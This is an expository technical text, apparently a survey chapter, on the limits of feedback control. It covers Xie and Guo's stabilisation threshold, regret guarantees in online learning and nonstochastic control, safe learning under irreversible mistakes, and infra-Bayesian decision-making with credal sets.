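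The learning-based results of 2025 and 2026 still rely on assumptions of this kind, such as the known growth limits in *L₁-DRAC*. The threshold on unmodelled behaviour in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* resembles the small-gain condition, with a learned model in place of the transfer function P.

A controller that kept measuring while it ran could narrow the ranges for a and b, and might succeed where no fixed k does. But all feedback has limits, and for one class of plants Liang-Liang Xie and Lei Guo calculated exactly how much uncertainty feedback can handle.

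## How much structural uncertainty feedback can overcome

In robust and adaptive control, theorists usually pick a kind of controller and then prove which plants it can handle. Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, asked instead what the best possible controller could do. They allowed every feedback law, meaning any rule that computes the next input from the outputs so far, and found an exact limit for plants of the form

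y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1)

The noise w is bounded, but the controller doesn't know the bound. The function f is fixed and unknown, and the only restriction on it is how steep it can be over long distances. The measure of steepness is the generalised Lipschitz norm:

‖f‖ = lim (α→∞) sup |f(x) − f(x′)| / (|x − x′| + α)

If this norm is below L, then |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most L|x − x′| + c for some constant c. The constant allows jumps and wiggles. For example, 2x + 100 sin x reaches a slope of 102, but its norm is 2.

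Xie and Guo proved that a single feedback law can keep the inputs and outputs bounded for every f with a norm of at most L if and only if L is below 3/2 + √2, or about 2.91. When L is below 1, the outputs stay bounded without control. Feedback therefore raises the limit on how steep f can be from 1 to about 2.91.

### Steering to the middle

After each step, the controller can subtract its own input from the new output, which leaves f(y(t)) plus noise. Its history is therefore a list of noisy readings of f at the outputs it has visited. Xie and Guo's controller uses the list like this:

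1. Find the past output nearest to the current one.
2. Use the reading of f there as an estimate of f at the current output.
3. Choose an input that cancels the estimate and adds a target value.
4. If the nearest past output is within a small distance ε, the target is the value the operator wants. Otherwise, it is the midpoint between the lowest and highest outputs so far.

The estimate is poor when the current output is far from all the earlier ones, so the controller first steers the output back toward earlier values. The formula does not contain L, c or the noise bound. As long as the outputs stay bounded, new ones eventually fall close to earlier ones, and the controller can then track its target with an error of at most about c plus twice the noise bound.

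### Where the number comes from

Let B(t) be the width of the range of outputs so far, and d the distance from the current output to the nearest earlier one. The estimate is off by at most Ld plus a constant, so the next output is at most that far from the midpoint of the range. Each end of the range is B(t)/2 from the midpoint, so the range can grow by at most Ld − B(t)/2 plus the constant.

The distance d can't exceed the largest amount by which the range has grown in one step. If the current output is outside the old range, d is the latest growth. If it is inside, it lies in a gap that some earlier growth left behind. In the worst case every growth is the largest yet, and without the constant this gives

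B(t+1) − B(t) = L[B(t) − B(t−1)] − B(t)/2

or B(t+1) = (L + 1/2)B(t) − L·B(t−1).

The solutions depend on the roots of z² − (L + 1/2)z + L = 0, which are complex when (L + 1/2)² < 4L, or equivalently when L is between 3/2 − √2 and 3/2 + √2. With complex roots, every solution oscillates about zero, so it eventually turns downwards. A range of past outputs can't shrink, so a downturn in the formula means the actual range has stopped growing. When L is below 3/2 − √2 (about 0.09), the roots are real but less than 1, and the solutions die out. When L is at least 3/2 + √2, both roots are real and greater than 1, and the range can grow forever.

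Yao (2026), in *Universal Stabilization with Six Records*, gives an example in which the outputs follow this recurrence exactly while they are rising. The plant is f(x) = Lx + 1, the output starts at 0 and there is no noise. With the controller always aiming for the midpoint, the outputs are:

| Step | L = 2 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 9.25 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 21.9 |
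| 5 | 5.56 | 48.8 |
| 6 | 2.69 | 105 |

At L = 2, the output turns back after four steps and never leaves the range again. At L = 3, the roots are 1.5 and 2, and the output eventually roughly doubles at every step.

Stability here only means that the output has some finite bound. At L = 2.9, just under the limit, the output in the same formula climbs for 52 steps to about 900 billion, which no physical plant would survive, before it turns back.

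### An opponent who chooses the plant

The table shows one controller failing on a straight line, which a better controller could have learned from two readings. To show that every controller fails on something, Xie and Guo construct a bad f for each feedback law. We can picture an opponent who fills in the function as the run proceeds:

1. The current output lies outside all the earlier ones, at a distance d from the nearest. The readings so far fix f at the earlier outputs. At the current output, f can still be anything within Ld of its value at that nearest one.
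2. The controller chooses its input.
3. The highest and lowest values still open to the opponent lead to next outputs that are 2Ld apart. Whatever the input was, at least one of them is Ld or more from the midpoint of the range, and the opponent picks that one.
4. The range therefore grows by at least Ld − B/2, the same expression as before. If L is 3, the range at least doubles every time.
5. Straight lines between the chosen points give a function that is nowhere steeper than L.

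The controller can fail even if the plant stays the same throughout the run. The feedback law is a fixed rule, so the opponent could work out all of the controller's moves in advance and write down f before the start. Liu (2026) proves in *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* that an f that causes failure exists even without noise, and even when L is exactly at the limit.

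The proof allows the control law to be any function of the complete history, even one that no computer could calculate, so more memory or computing power can't raise the limit. To do better, the controller needs more information about f, and it can't get this from the data in time because each reading arrives only after the controller has acted.

Memory matters little below the limit too. Xie and Guo's controller stores every past reading. They suggested dividing the outputs into small intervals and keeping one reading for each, but Yao shows that the number of readings this requires has no upper bound as L approaches the limit. Yao's controller needs at most six readings and five other numbers for every L below 2.91. It deletes a reading when the readings on either side of it are at most 2R apart, where R is the largest one-step growth of the range so far or a sixth of its present width,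 whichever is greater. Seven readings can't all survive, because they would span more than 6R and the range is at most 6R wide. In a simulated voltage converter, this controller kept between two and six readings, while the interval method kept up to 190.

The impossibility result is about the worst f, so it doesn't imply that controllers usually fail when L is above 2.91. The worst f may zigzag in a way few real plants would. A controller designed for straight-line functions will do very well on plants that are nearly straight, however steep, but it then relies on a structural assumption. The no-free-lunch theorem implies something similar about prediction. Xie and Guo's positive result is perhaps more surprising, since a limit on steepness is very little to know about a plant.

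### What extra knowledge is worth

Suppose the controller also knows that f is symmetric, so that a reading at x reveals the value at −x. It can then aim for zero instead of the midpoint. If a(t) is the largest distance from zero so far, the worst case becomes

a(t+1) = L[a(t) − a(t−1)]

The roots of z² − Lz + L = 0 are complex for L between 0 and 4, so the limit rises from 2.91 to 4.

Knowing the form of f helps much more. Suppose f(y) is an unknown coefficient θ times a known function that grows like y^b. Guo reports in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* that feedback can stabilise this plant if b is below 4, but cannot guarantee stability if b is 4 or more. A plant that grows like y³ has no finite L, so it is far outside the range of the first theorem. Without noise, feedback could stabilise the plant for any b, but noise leaves a small error in the estimate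 of θ, which the plant multiplies by an ever larger y^b.

Other kinds of ignorance lower the critical exponent. Li and Guo, in *A New Critical Case for Adaptive Nonlinear Stabilization*, study an unknown input gain, the number that multiplies u. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, studies an unknown b:

| Unknown, besides the coefficient θ | Critical exponent |
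|---|---|
| nothing | 4 |
| the input gain | 3 |
| the exponent, which is on a known finite list | 4 |
| the exponent, which may be anywhere in an interval | 3√3/2 ≈ 2.60 |

The last two rows show that the form of the uncertainty can matter more than its size. One feedback law can handle both cases if b is either 2.7 or 2.8, but no law can handle every case if b can be anything from 2.7 to 2.8. At any one output, a change in the coefficient can have the same effect as a change in the exponent, so a single reading fits many plants that behave very differently at larger outputs. A short list presumably helps because the controller can rule out the wrong exponents, whereas an interval always contains others arbitrarily close to the true one.

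Feedback also becomes less effective as the number of unknown coefficients grows. Guo notes that with enough separate power terms, it generally fails for any leading exponent above 1. *A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) works out the limits for power terms when both their coefficients and the input gain are unknown.

Linear systems are the opposite extreme. *Robust stabilization of discrete-time linear systems requires nonlinear dynamic feedback* (2026) proves that one nonlinear controller with memory can stabilise any closed and bounded set of linear systems, however steep their slopes, provided each system can be stabilised on its own. The controller must measure the full state, and the proof does not cover noise.

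### More variables, lower limits

In the original problem, the next output depends only on the current one. Zhang and Guo (2002), in *A limit to the capability of feedback*, let f depend on the last p outputs, with L multiplying the sum of the differences in all of them. They proved that no feedback law can stabilise every such plant if

L + 1/2 ≥ (1 + 1/p)(pL)^(1/(p+1))

For p = 1, this gives the known threshold of 2.91. The threshold drops to about 1.80 for p = 2 and about 1.41 for p = 3. The inequality also holds when L is close to zero, but those plants are stable without control, so only the upper threshold matters. Guo's survey leaves open whether feedback always succeeds below the upper threshold when p is greater than 1. *Further results on limitations to the capability of feedback* (2008) extends the impossibility result to plants with a different steepness for each past output.

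Liu's game-theoretic paper covers plants with d outputs and a separate input for each. There is again an exact limit on the steepness L, and it never rises as d increases. In two dimensions the limit is between 1.4 and 2.91. For large d it is close to 1 + (log d)/(2d), and with 100 outputs it is below 1.141. Plants with L below 1 need no control, so with 100 outputs feedback raises the tolerable steepness by at most about 14 per cent. In one dimension, an output within the old range always has past outputs on both sides, but in 100 dimensions the plant can keep moving in directions where the controller has no nearby readings.

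*Feedback Capacity over Networks* (Li and Shi, 2017) considers networks whose nodes all have the same unknown f. The limit becomes 2.91 divided by the largest total weight of the links into any one node, so a total weight of 2 halves it to about 1.46. This limit is for the worst network with that weight, and particular networks might do better because nodes with the same f can learn from one another's readings. If nodes see only their neighbours, Li and Shi can guarantee stability only up to a lower bound that depends on the network. The full limit applies again if the nodes also share the highest and lowest states in the network.

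### Acting faster

All these limits assume that the controller acts once per step. In continuous time, with dx/dt = f(x) + u and |f(x)| at most L|x| + c, the rule u = −Kx keeps x bounded for any L, provided K is larger than L, because the feedback is larger than f when x is far from zero. The controller never has to estimate f.

A digital controller is in between, because it measures x every h seconds and holds its input constant in the meantime. Guo reports that stabilisation is possible if Lh is below log 4, about 1.39, and impossible if Lh is above 7.53. If L is 10 per second, sampling every 0.13 seconds is fast enough and sampling every 0.76 seconds is too slow. Faster sampling can therefore make up for ignorance about f. However, Ren, Cheng and Guo (2014) point out in *Further Results on Limitations of Sampled-Data Feedback* that physical and computational constraints often rule out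 faster sampling.

High gain and fast sampling also work only if the input acts on x without delay, which it didn't in the Rohrs plant. The discrete-time theorem similarly requires the input to add directly to the next output, with a known strength and sign. It therefore doesn't cover a heater rewired to cool, however small L is. It also doesn't cover a plant whose f changes during the run, because the controller's old readings would then describe a function that no longer applies.

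## Guarantees relative to the best available rule

Xie and Guo's limit concerns controllers that must work on every plant in a given set. A learner can aim more modestly to do nearly as well as the best rule on a chosen list, called a comparison class, whatever the truth is. The list does not have to contain the truth, so this kind of guarantee needs no realizability assumption.

### Agnostic learning

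David Haussler and, in 1994, Michael Kearns, Robert Schapire and Linda Sellie developed this idea for learning from examples, under the name agnostic learning. Suppose a learner has a finite list H of rules for judging papayas, all of them possibly wrong, and picks the one with the fewest errors on n examples. Its pick will be within ε of the best rule on the list if every rule's error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error rate. For each rule, the chance of a larger gap is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Adding up these chances over the whole list shows that the learner succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

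n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε²

With 1,000 rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 2,120 papayas. About 100 would be enough if one of the rules were perfect, because the earlier bound divides by ε instead of ε².

Agnostic learning still assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one source. If the grower switches to another variety of papaya, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Prediction with expert advice

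Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, assume nothing about how the data arise. Each morning, N experts, which can be people, programs or fixed rules, give their probabilities of rain, and a forecaster combines them into a single probability p. The forecaster loses 1 − p if it rains and p if it doesn't. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* that nobody can define the forecaster's risk without a probabilistic model. The usual standard is instead regret, the forecaster's total loss minus that of the best expert.

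The exponential-weights algorithm keeps regret low:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Predict the weighted average of the experts' predictions.
3. After the outcome, multiply each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The proof in *Prediction, Learning, and Games* follows the total weight, which starts at N. If the forecaster does badly in some round, the experts with most of the weight must have done badly too, so the total falls. More precisely, a round in which the forecaster loses ℓ multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). But the total can never fall below the weight of the best expert, e^(−ηL), where L is that expert's total loss. Combining the two facts over T rounds gives

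regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large if η is small, because the forecaster is slow to drop bad experts. The second is large if η is large, because the forecaster overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N/T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln N/2)

With 16 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.047 and the regret is at most about 118, or 0.012 per round. This bound holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent to maximize regret. The proof requires only that the loss stays between 0 and 1 and is convex in the prediction, meaning that the loss of an average of predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and their co-authors also show that no algorithm can improve on the constant when N and T are large.

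A forecaster who doesn't know T in advance can lower η gradually. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proves a regret bound of √(T ln N) for this version, or about 167 in the example. A forecaster who knows in advance that one expert will do very well can choose η to get a smaller bound, about 26 if that expert's total loss will be 100.

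With log-loss and η = 1, exponential weights are exactly a Bayesian posterior, which under independent draws concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence. Exponential weights also let the user choose a loss more relevant to the task. In the earlier example of a coin with a 54 per cent chance of heads, the posterior concentrated on the hypothesis that the chance was 30 per cent, and a forecaster who relies on that hypothesis always calls tails. If the forecaster instead applies exponential weights to the rules "always heads" and "always tails", with the number of mistakes as the loss, the weights will come to favour "always heads".

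### When every expert is bad

Suppose the best of the 16 experts loses 4,900 units over the 10,000 days. The bound still holds, but it is useless because it guarantees only that the forecaster loses at most 5,018, while anyone who says "50 per cent" every day loses exactly 5,000.

Adding experts raises the regret bound only slowly at first. A seventeenth expert who always says "50 per cent" raises it from 118 to 119, and a million experts would raise it only to 263. But if the forecaster includes an expert for each of the 2^10,000 possible sequences of rainy and dry days, one of them is certain to be perfect, and the regret bound is about 5,887, which is a weaker guarantee than guessing gives. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, someone still has to decide beforehand which patterns to look for.

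### When the world responds

Rain doesn't depend on the forecast, but a plant's next output depends on the controller's last input. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning in such cases. Write f_t(a₁, …, a_t) for the loss in round t, which may depend on every action so far. Ordinary regret is

Σ f_t(a₁, …, a_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(a₁, …, a_(t−1), y)

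The second sum replaces each action with y but leaves the history before it unchanged. No real player could get that total, because playing y throughout would have changed the history. Policy regret makes the comparison with a player who really does play y every time:

Σ f_t(a₁, …, a_t) − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, give a short game in which the two measures can rank strategies in opposite orders. In terms of losses, and with two actions, the rules are:

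- If the last two actions differed, the player loses 1, whatever the present action is.
- If they were the same, repeating that action costs 1/2 and changing it costs nothing.

Over 1,000 rounds, ignoring the first two, two simple strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Actual loss | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action every round | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Alternate between the two | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |

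Repeating one action is the best a player can do in the long run, but it has high ordinary regret because changing action in any single round would have brought no loss. The alternating player loses the maximum in every round but has no ordinary regret, because by then either action would have lost the maximum. The two measures don't always conflict, even here, since a player who changes action every second round also loses about 500 and has low regret of both kinds. Policy regret is also low in repeated games where both players use learning algorithms that have low ordinary regret and change their behaviour only gradually.

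Arora and colleagues showed in 2012 that a simple method achieves low policy regret when losses depend only on the last m actions. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds, then updates on the block's average loss. Choices made before a block therefore affect only its first m rounds. Learning is slower with this method, since an ordinary regret bound of order √T becomes a policy regret bound of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

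### Mistakes that can't be undone

If losses can depend on every action the learner has ever taken, no learning algorithm can guarantee low policy regret. Suppose one first action leads to a loss of 0 in every later round and the other to a loss of 1, and the learner doesn't know which is which. However it chooses, in one of the two possible cases it picks the bad action with probability at least 1/2, so its expected policy regret over T rounds is at least about T/2. It can tell which action was bad after one round, but no later action changes the losses. For the same reason, its ordinary regret is zero.

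Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They note that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour, which is acceptable only if the learner can recover from any error. Some theorems assume this directly, for example by resetting the learner from time to time. Others judge the learner only from the state it has reached, so a learner stuck in Hell counts as optimal. A third group gives the learner enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster. (The regret bounds of infra-Bayesianism also leave out environments with such traps.)

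Plaut and his co-authors study a learner that acts alone in states that resemble ones it has seen and asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar ones. They prove that its regret relative to the mentor and its number of questions can both grow more slowly than T, even when some errors are permanent and the number of states is infinite.

The learner needs a reliable measure of which states are similar, and the mentor's policy must belong to a class that is learnable when errors do no lasting harm. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), shows that without such restrictions, any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Learning can also be very slow. The regret bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of values that describe a state. With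 ten values, and ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per step falls by only about half over a million steps.

### Nonstochastic control

Engineers can often avoid permanent mistakes by starting with a controller that keeps the plant stable. Nonstochastic control builds on this and applies regret to feedback loops. The founding result is by Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*. The plant is

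x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

where x is the state, u the input and w a disturbance. The disturbances can follow any pattern up to a maximum size W. The cost of each step can be any convex function of state and input, and the controller sees it only after acting. Its total cost is compared with that of the best fixed rule u = −Kx, chosen with hindsight from those that stabilise the plant by a set margin. Each rule is charged for the states it would itself have produced, as in policy regret.

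The controller uses a different form of rule, the disturbance-action policy:

u(t) = −K₀x(t) + M₁w(t−1) + … + M_H w(t−H)

K₀ is a known stabilising gain, and the controller learns the matrices M. It can calculate each past disturbance as x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t), because A and B are known.

A plant with a single variable, x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t), shows the advantage of this form. Under u = −kx, a disturbance's effect on the state is multiplied by (a − k) at every step, or by (a − k)^i after i steps. The total cost is then generally not convex in k, and a search for the best k can get stuck. Under u = −k₀x + m·w(t−1), with c = a − k₀, the successive effects of a disturbance are 1, c + m, c(c + m) and so on. These are all linear in m, so the cost is convex and the controller can improve m through small steps that reduce the cost. Old disturbances fade because K₀ stabilises the plant, so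 H only has to grow like log T. This fading limits the influence of the past, as the short memory does in the block method.

The regret is at most a constant times

GW²√T log T

where G limits how steeply the costs rise. The average extra cost per step therefore tends to zero. Robust control prepares for the worst disturbance, whereas this controller adapts to the disturbances that actually occur.

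Besides A, B and K₀, the result assumes that the controller can measure the full state. *The Nonstochastic Control Problem* (Hazan, Kakade and Singh, 2019) removes the need to know A and B. Its controller adds random inputs to K₀'s for about T^(2/3) steps, estimates the two matrices, and then proceeds as before. Ordinary least squares can give wrong estimates here because the disturbances may be correlated with the state, but they can't be correlated with random inputs. The regret rises to order T^(2/3), and the controller must still be given a stabilising gain before it has identified the plant.

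The limited comparison class is unavoidable. *Making Non-Stochastic Control (Almost) as Easy as Stochastic* (2020) points out that when the costs are adversarial, no controller can guarantee sublinear regret against the best possible control law, even in simple settings without noise. Knowing more about the costs helps. *Logarithmic Regret for Adversarial Online Control* (2020) shows that regret can grow only like log T if the costs are known quadratic functions and the plant is also known.

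### Can a disturbance stand in for missing dynamics?

Hazan and colleagues suggest that the disturbances can represent a plant's departures from linearity, which would let nonstochastic control deal with unmodelled structure very generally. But they also assume that the disturbances are fixed at the start and don't depend on the inputs, whereas the effect of a missing lag depends on the inputs.

A wrong coefficient in the model can make an unstable rule look good. Suppose the model is x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) and the real plant is x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t). The controller records the difference, 0.5x(t), as a disturbance. While it runs u = −x, the real state halves at every step, so the recorded disturbances soon fade. Replaying the same record with u = −0.4x makes that rule look good too, because on the model it multiplies the state by 0.6 at each step. On the real plant it would multiply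 the state by 1.1, and the state would grow without limit.

The comparison holds the disturbances fixed, even though another rule would have changed them. Ordinary regret has the same flaw. In the Rohrs simulations, the theory covers the sine waves but not the hidden poles.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking* (Xu, 2026) greatly widens the comparison class to any N policies, including nonlinear ones that engineers designed by unrelated methods. The algorithm requires a known, linear plant. It calculates the path that each policy would have produced, averages the paths with exponential weights, and steers the plant along the average. The regret is of order √(T log N), provided the paths stay within a bounded distance of one another and the plant can move between them at bounded cost. Xu also proves that, under further conditions, no other method can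 improve on this bound by more than a factor that depends on the plant.

Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, reach the same rate for known nonlinear plants, where the algorithm must apply one of N given controllers at a time. Exponential weights set the probability of each controller, a sampling rule keeps switches rare, and a filter enforces a minimum time between them. In one simulation, two of the controllers were stable on their own but alternating between them was not, and the filter required at least seven steps between switches. When the researchers removed the filter and chose costs that encouraged switching, both the regret and the state became much larger.

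Both methods need a correct model of the plant to calculate what every candidate would have cost. For unknown plants, *Online switching control with stability and regret guarantees* (Li, Preiss and colleagues, 2023) had already allowed candidates that destabilise the plant, as long as at least one has suitable stability properties. Its algorithm learns only from the costs it actually incurs, and Xu gives its regret as roughly N^(1/3)T^(2/3), plus a fixed amount for the unstable candidates.

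*Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (Navsalkar, Zhou and Tzoumas, 2026) is about a drone following a target whose pattern of movement is unknown and may switch. Several predictors learn at the same time. Some learn and forget quickly, while others are slower but more accurate, and a version of exponential weights chooses between them. The regret bound grows with the prediction error and sublinearly with the number of switches. Across all the targets in simulation and on real drones, every competing method had an average tracking error at least 38 per cent higher than this method's. The proof assumes that the target doesn't react to the drone, although some targets in the experiments did.

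Other results show what happens when the model's form is wrong. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) uses a bound for robots with partly unknown dynamics, relative to a controller that knows everything in advance:

regret ≤ O(T^(3/4)) + O(√(T·Σ‖e_t‖²))

Here e_t is the part of the dynamics that the model leaves out at step t. If it stays at 0.1, the second term is proportional to 0.1T. Ignoring constants, the first term falls to about 0.03 per step after a million steps, while the second stays at 0.1 per step however long the robot walks. The paper sets e_t to zero and assumes that a sum of chosen basis functions can express the unknown dynamics exactly, which is the realizability assumption again. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* allows a small unmodelled term, but part of its bound on the tracking error depends on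 the size of that term and does not shrink with time.

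## Planning with sets of probability distributions

When the form of a model is wrong, a regret bound for a feedback loop usually contains a term that never shrinks. Another approach is to let a hypothesis describe a few regularities and leave the rest open, instead of giving a probability to everything that could happen. Such a hypothesis can be true without being complete. This idea comes largely from agent foundations, the mathematical study of what idealised agents could believe and do. Researchers in this field expect any real-world agent to be misspecified.

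### Why an agent can't hold its whole world in mind

One reason an agent can't form a complete hypothesis about the world is limited computing power. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent in it. The agent is also part of that world, so a complete hypothesis would have to predict the agent's own actions. Self-reference is possible, since a program can contain its own source code, but an agent can't simulate itself and its surroundings in full before it acts. And if it could read a prediction of its next action, it could do the opposite.

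Other agents cause a similar problem even in simple games. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play matching pennies, where Alice wins if their coins show the same face and Bob wins if they differ. Alice assumes that Bob shows heads with some fixed probability. She can do well against every such opponent by counting how often he has shown each face and matching the more common one. But her play now depends on his past moves, so Bob would be wrong to make the same assumption about her. Adding such counting strategies to the class of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem, because a strategy that exploits them may be even more complicated.

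The grain-of-truth problem is to find a broad, natural class of strategies that contains a good learner for that same class. Kosoy and Pathak still count it as open in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). The main progress uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. They answer at random when any definite answer would contradict itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm's guesses can converge to its answers. In general, nobody can tell when the guesses have become accurate enough, so the result doesn't give a practical agent.

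### Betting with a range of probabilities

Suppose an urn contains red and black balls, and all we know is that the chance of drawing red is between 0.4 and 0.7. A correct bet pays £1. The guaranteed average winnings are:

- bet on red: £0.40, if the chance of red is 0.4
- bet on black: £0.30, if the chance of red is 0.7
- toss a fair coin to choose the colour: £0.50, since 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for every p

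The range from 0.4 to 0.7 is an example of a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. Convex means that it includes every average of its members, and adding these averages never changes the worst case. The maxmin rule chooses the action whose worst expected reward over the set is highest:

a* = argmax over a of [min over P in the set of E_P(reward of a)]

Here it chooses the coin toss. A Bayesian would settle on one probability, say 0.55, and bet on red, because randomising never improves the expected reward under a single distribution. The coin helps only if the chance of red doesn't depend on how the coin lands. If an opponent could see the toss and then set the chance of red, the guarantee would drop to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, and betting on red would be better.

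Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maxmin rule in 1989 from axioms about preferences. The most distinctive axiom requires anyone who is indifferent between two bets to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

The rule also accounts for the Ellsberg paradox, a well-known pattern in human choices that *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses to introduce the rule. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet on either colour less if the ball comes from the second urn. No single probability of red explains this, because the values of the two bets on an urn would then have to add up to the full prize. If the chance of red in the second urn can be anywhere from 0.5 − t to 0.5 + t, each bet is worth only 0.5 − t of the prize under the rule. This explains the behaviour but doesn't show that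 it is wise.

### Penalties and known sets

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought ideas from robust control into economics with a softer version of worst-case reasoning. The decision-maker has a reference model p and values an action with payoff u at

min over q of [E_q(u) + θ·D(q‖p)]

where D is the KL divergence. The imaginary opponent can choose any distribution q but pays for moving away from p. If p gives red a 0.55 chance, the £1 bet on red is worth about £0.43 at θ = 1 and £0.16 at θ = 0.2. As θ grows, the value approaches the ordinary expected value of £0.55.

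This rule requires a reference model and a value for θ, but not a sharp boundary between possible and impossible distributions. However cautious the decision-maker is, the rule treats any event with zero probability in the reference model as impossible, because the penalty for allowing it is infinite.

Robust Markov decision processes apply the maxmin rule to a series of decisions. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The robust version allows a set of distributions for each state and action. The planner works backwards from the last step, valuing each action by the worst distribution in its set. Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui studied this version in 2005.

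For instance, a delivery robot can choose between a long route that always takes 8 minutes and a short one that takes 4 minutes if clear and 12 if blocked. If the chance of a blockage is between 0.1 and 0.4, the short route takes at most 7.2 minutes on average, so the robot should take it. If the chance could be as high as 0.6, the worst average would be 8.8 minutes and the long route would be better.

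Someone has to supply the set of distributions, as with the set of plants in robust control. According to Appel and Kosoy, most learning research on robust decision processes uses a ball of distributions around a central model and trains the agent on the central model, which is usually a simulator. They want an agent that learns from the real environment which set applies.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

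Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, combines maxmin decisions with learning. Suppose a sequence of bits has a 0 in every even place and can have anything in the odd places. A conventional hypothesis must also assign probabilities to the odd bits, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can just be the set of all sequences with 0s in the even places.

More generally, an environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation after any history and action. In the simplest setting, a hypothesis M assigns each action a a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. An environment is consistent with M if its distribution always lies in the right set. Within that limit it can change over time and respond to the agent's past actions. The value of the hypothesis is the most that an agent who knew it could guarantee per round:

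V(M) = max over a of [min over P in M(a) of E_P(reward)]

The agent's regret over T rounds is T·V(M) minus its expected total reward in the worst environment consistent with M. A class of hypotheses is learnable if a single algorithm makes the regret per round go to zero for every M in the class.

Suppose the agent can either pass or guess each bit, winning a point if it is right and losing one if it is wrong. If we treat each pair of bits as one round, the hypothesis about even places has a value of 1, because the agent can guess 0 in the even places and pass in the odd ones. If several hypotheses are true at once, a learner with low regret will in the long run earn at least about as much per round as the highest of their values. If the odd places happen to hold only 1s, the agent could earn 2 points per round, but the guarantee is still 1 unless some hypothesis covers the odd places.

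The realizability assumption is weaker but remains, because at least one hypothesis must still be true. A designer can ensure that one is true by adding the hypothesis "anything may happen", whose value in this game is zero.

Ordinary Bayesian methods can sometimes succeed at this task. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a normalised version of Solomonoff's mixture learns to predict the 0s in the even positions, even if no computer could generate the odd bits. They left open what happens if the even bits are random with a fixed bias. An agent with partial hypotheses can represent either rule directly.

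### Updating without abandoning the plan

Credal sets cause trouble when an agent updates on new evidence. Suppose an agent has two models, A and B, and can't say how likely each is. A light will turn green or red. The agent receives 5 points if the light turns red, and must choose X or Y if it turns green. Under A, the chance of green is 0.5, X earns 10 and Y earns 1. Under B, the chance of green is 0.01, X earns nothing and Y earns 4.

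| Choice on green | Under A | Under B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, judged before the light | 7.5 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Y, judged before the light | 3 | 4.99 | 3 |
| X, judged after green | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, judged after green | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Before the agent sees the light, the best plan is to choose X on green. If it then sees green and conditions each model on that in the usual way, Y looks better, even though the plan already accounted for a green light. The agent switches because conditioning discards the information that green was very unlikely under B.

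Infra-Bayesian updating keeps two extra numbers with each distribution. The weight is the probability of the evidence under that distribution, and the offset is the part of the expected reward that comes from cases where the evidence is different. After green, A has a weight of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, while B has a weight of 0.01 and an offset of 0.99 × 5 = 4.95. Multiplying each reward by the weight and adding the offset gives the first two rows of the table again, so the agent keeps to X. A final rescaling doesn't change the ranking. The method makes the agent consistent, but what it does after green depends partly on what it would have earned after red.

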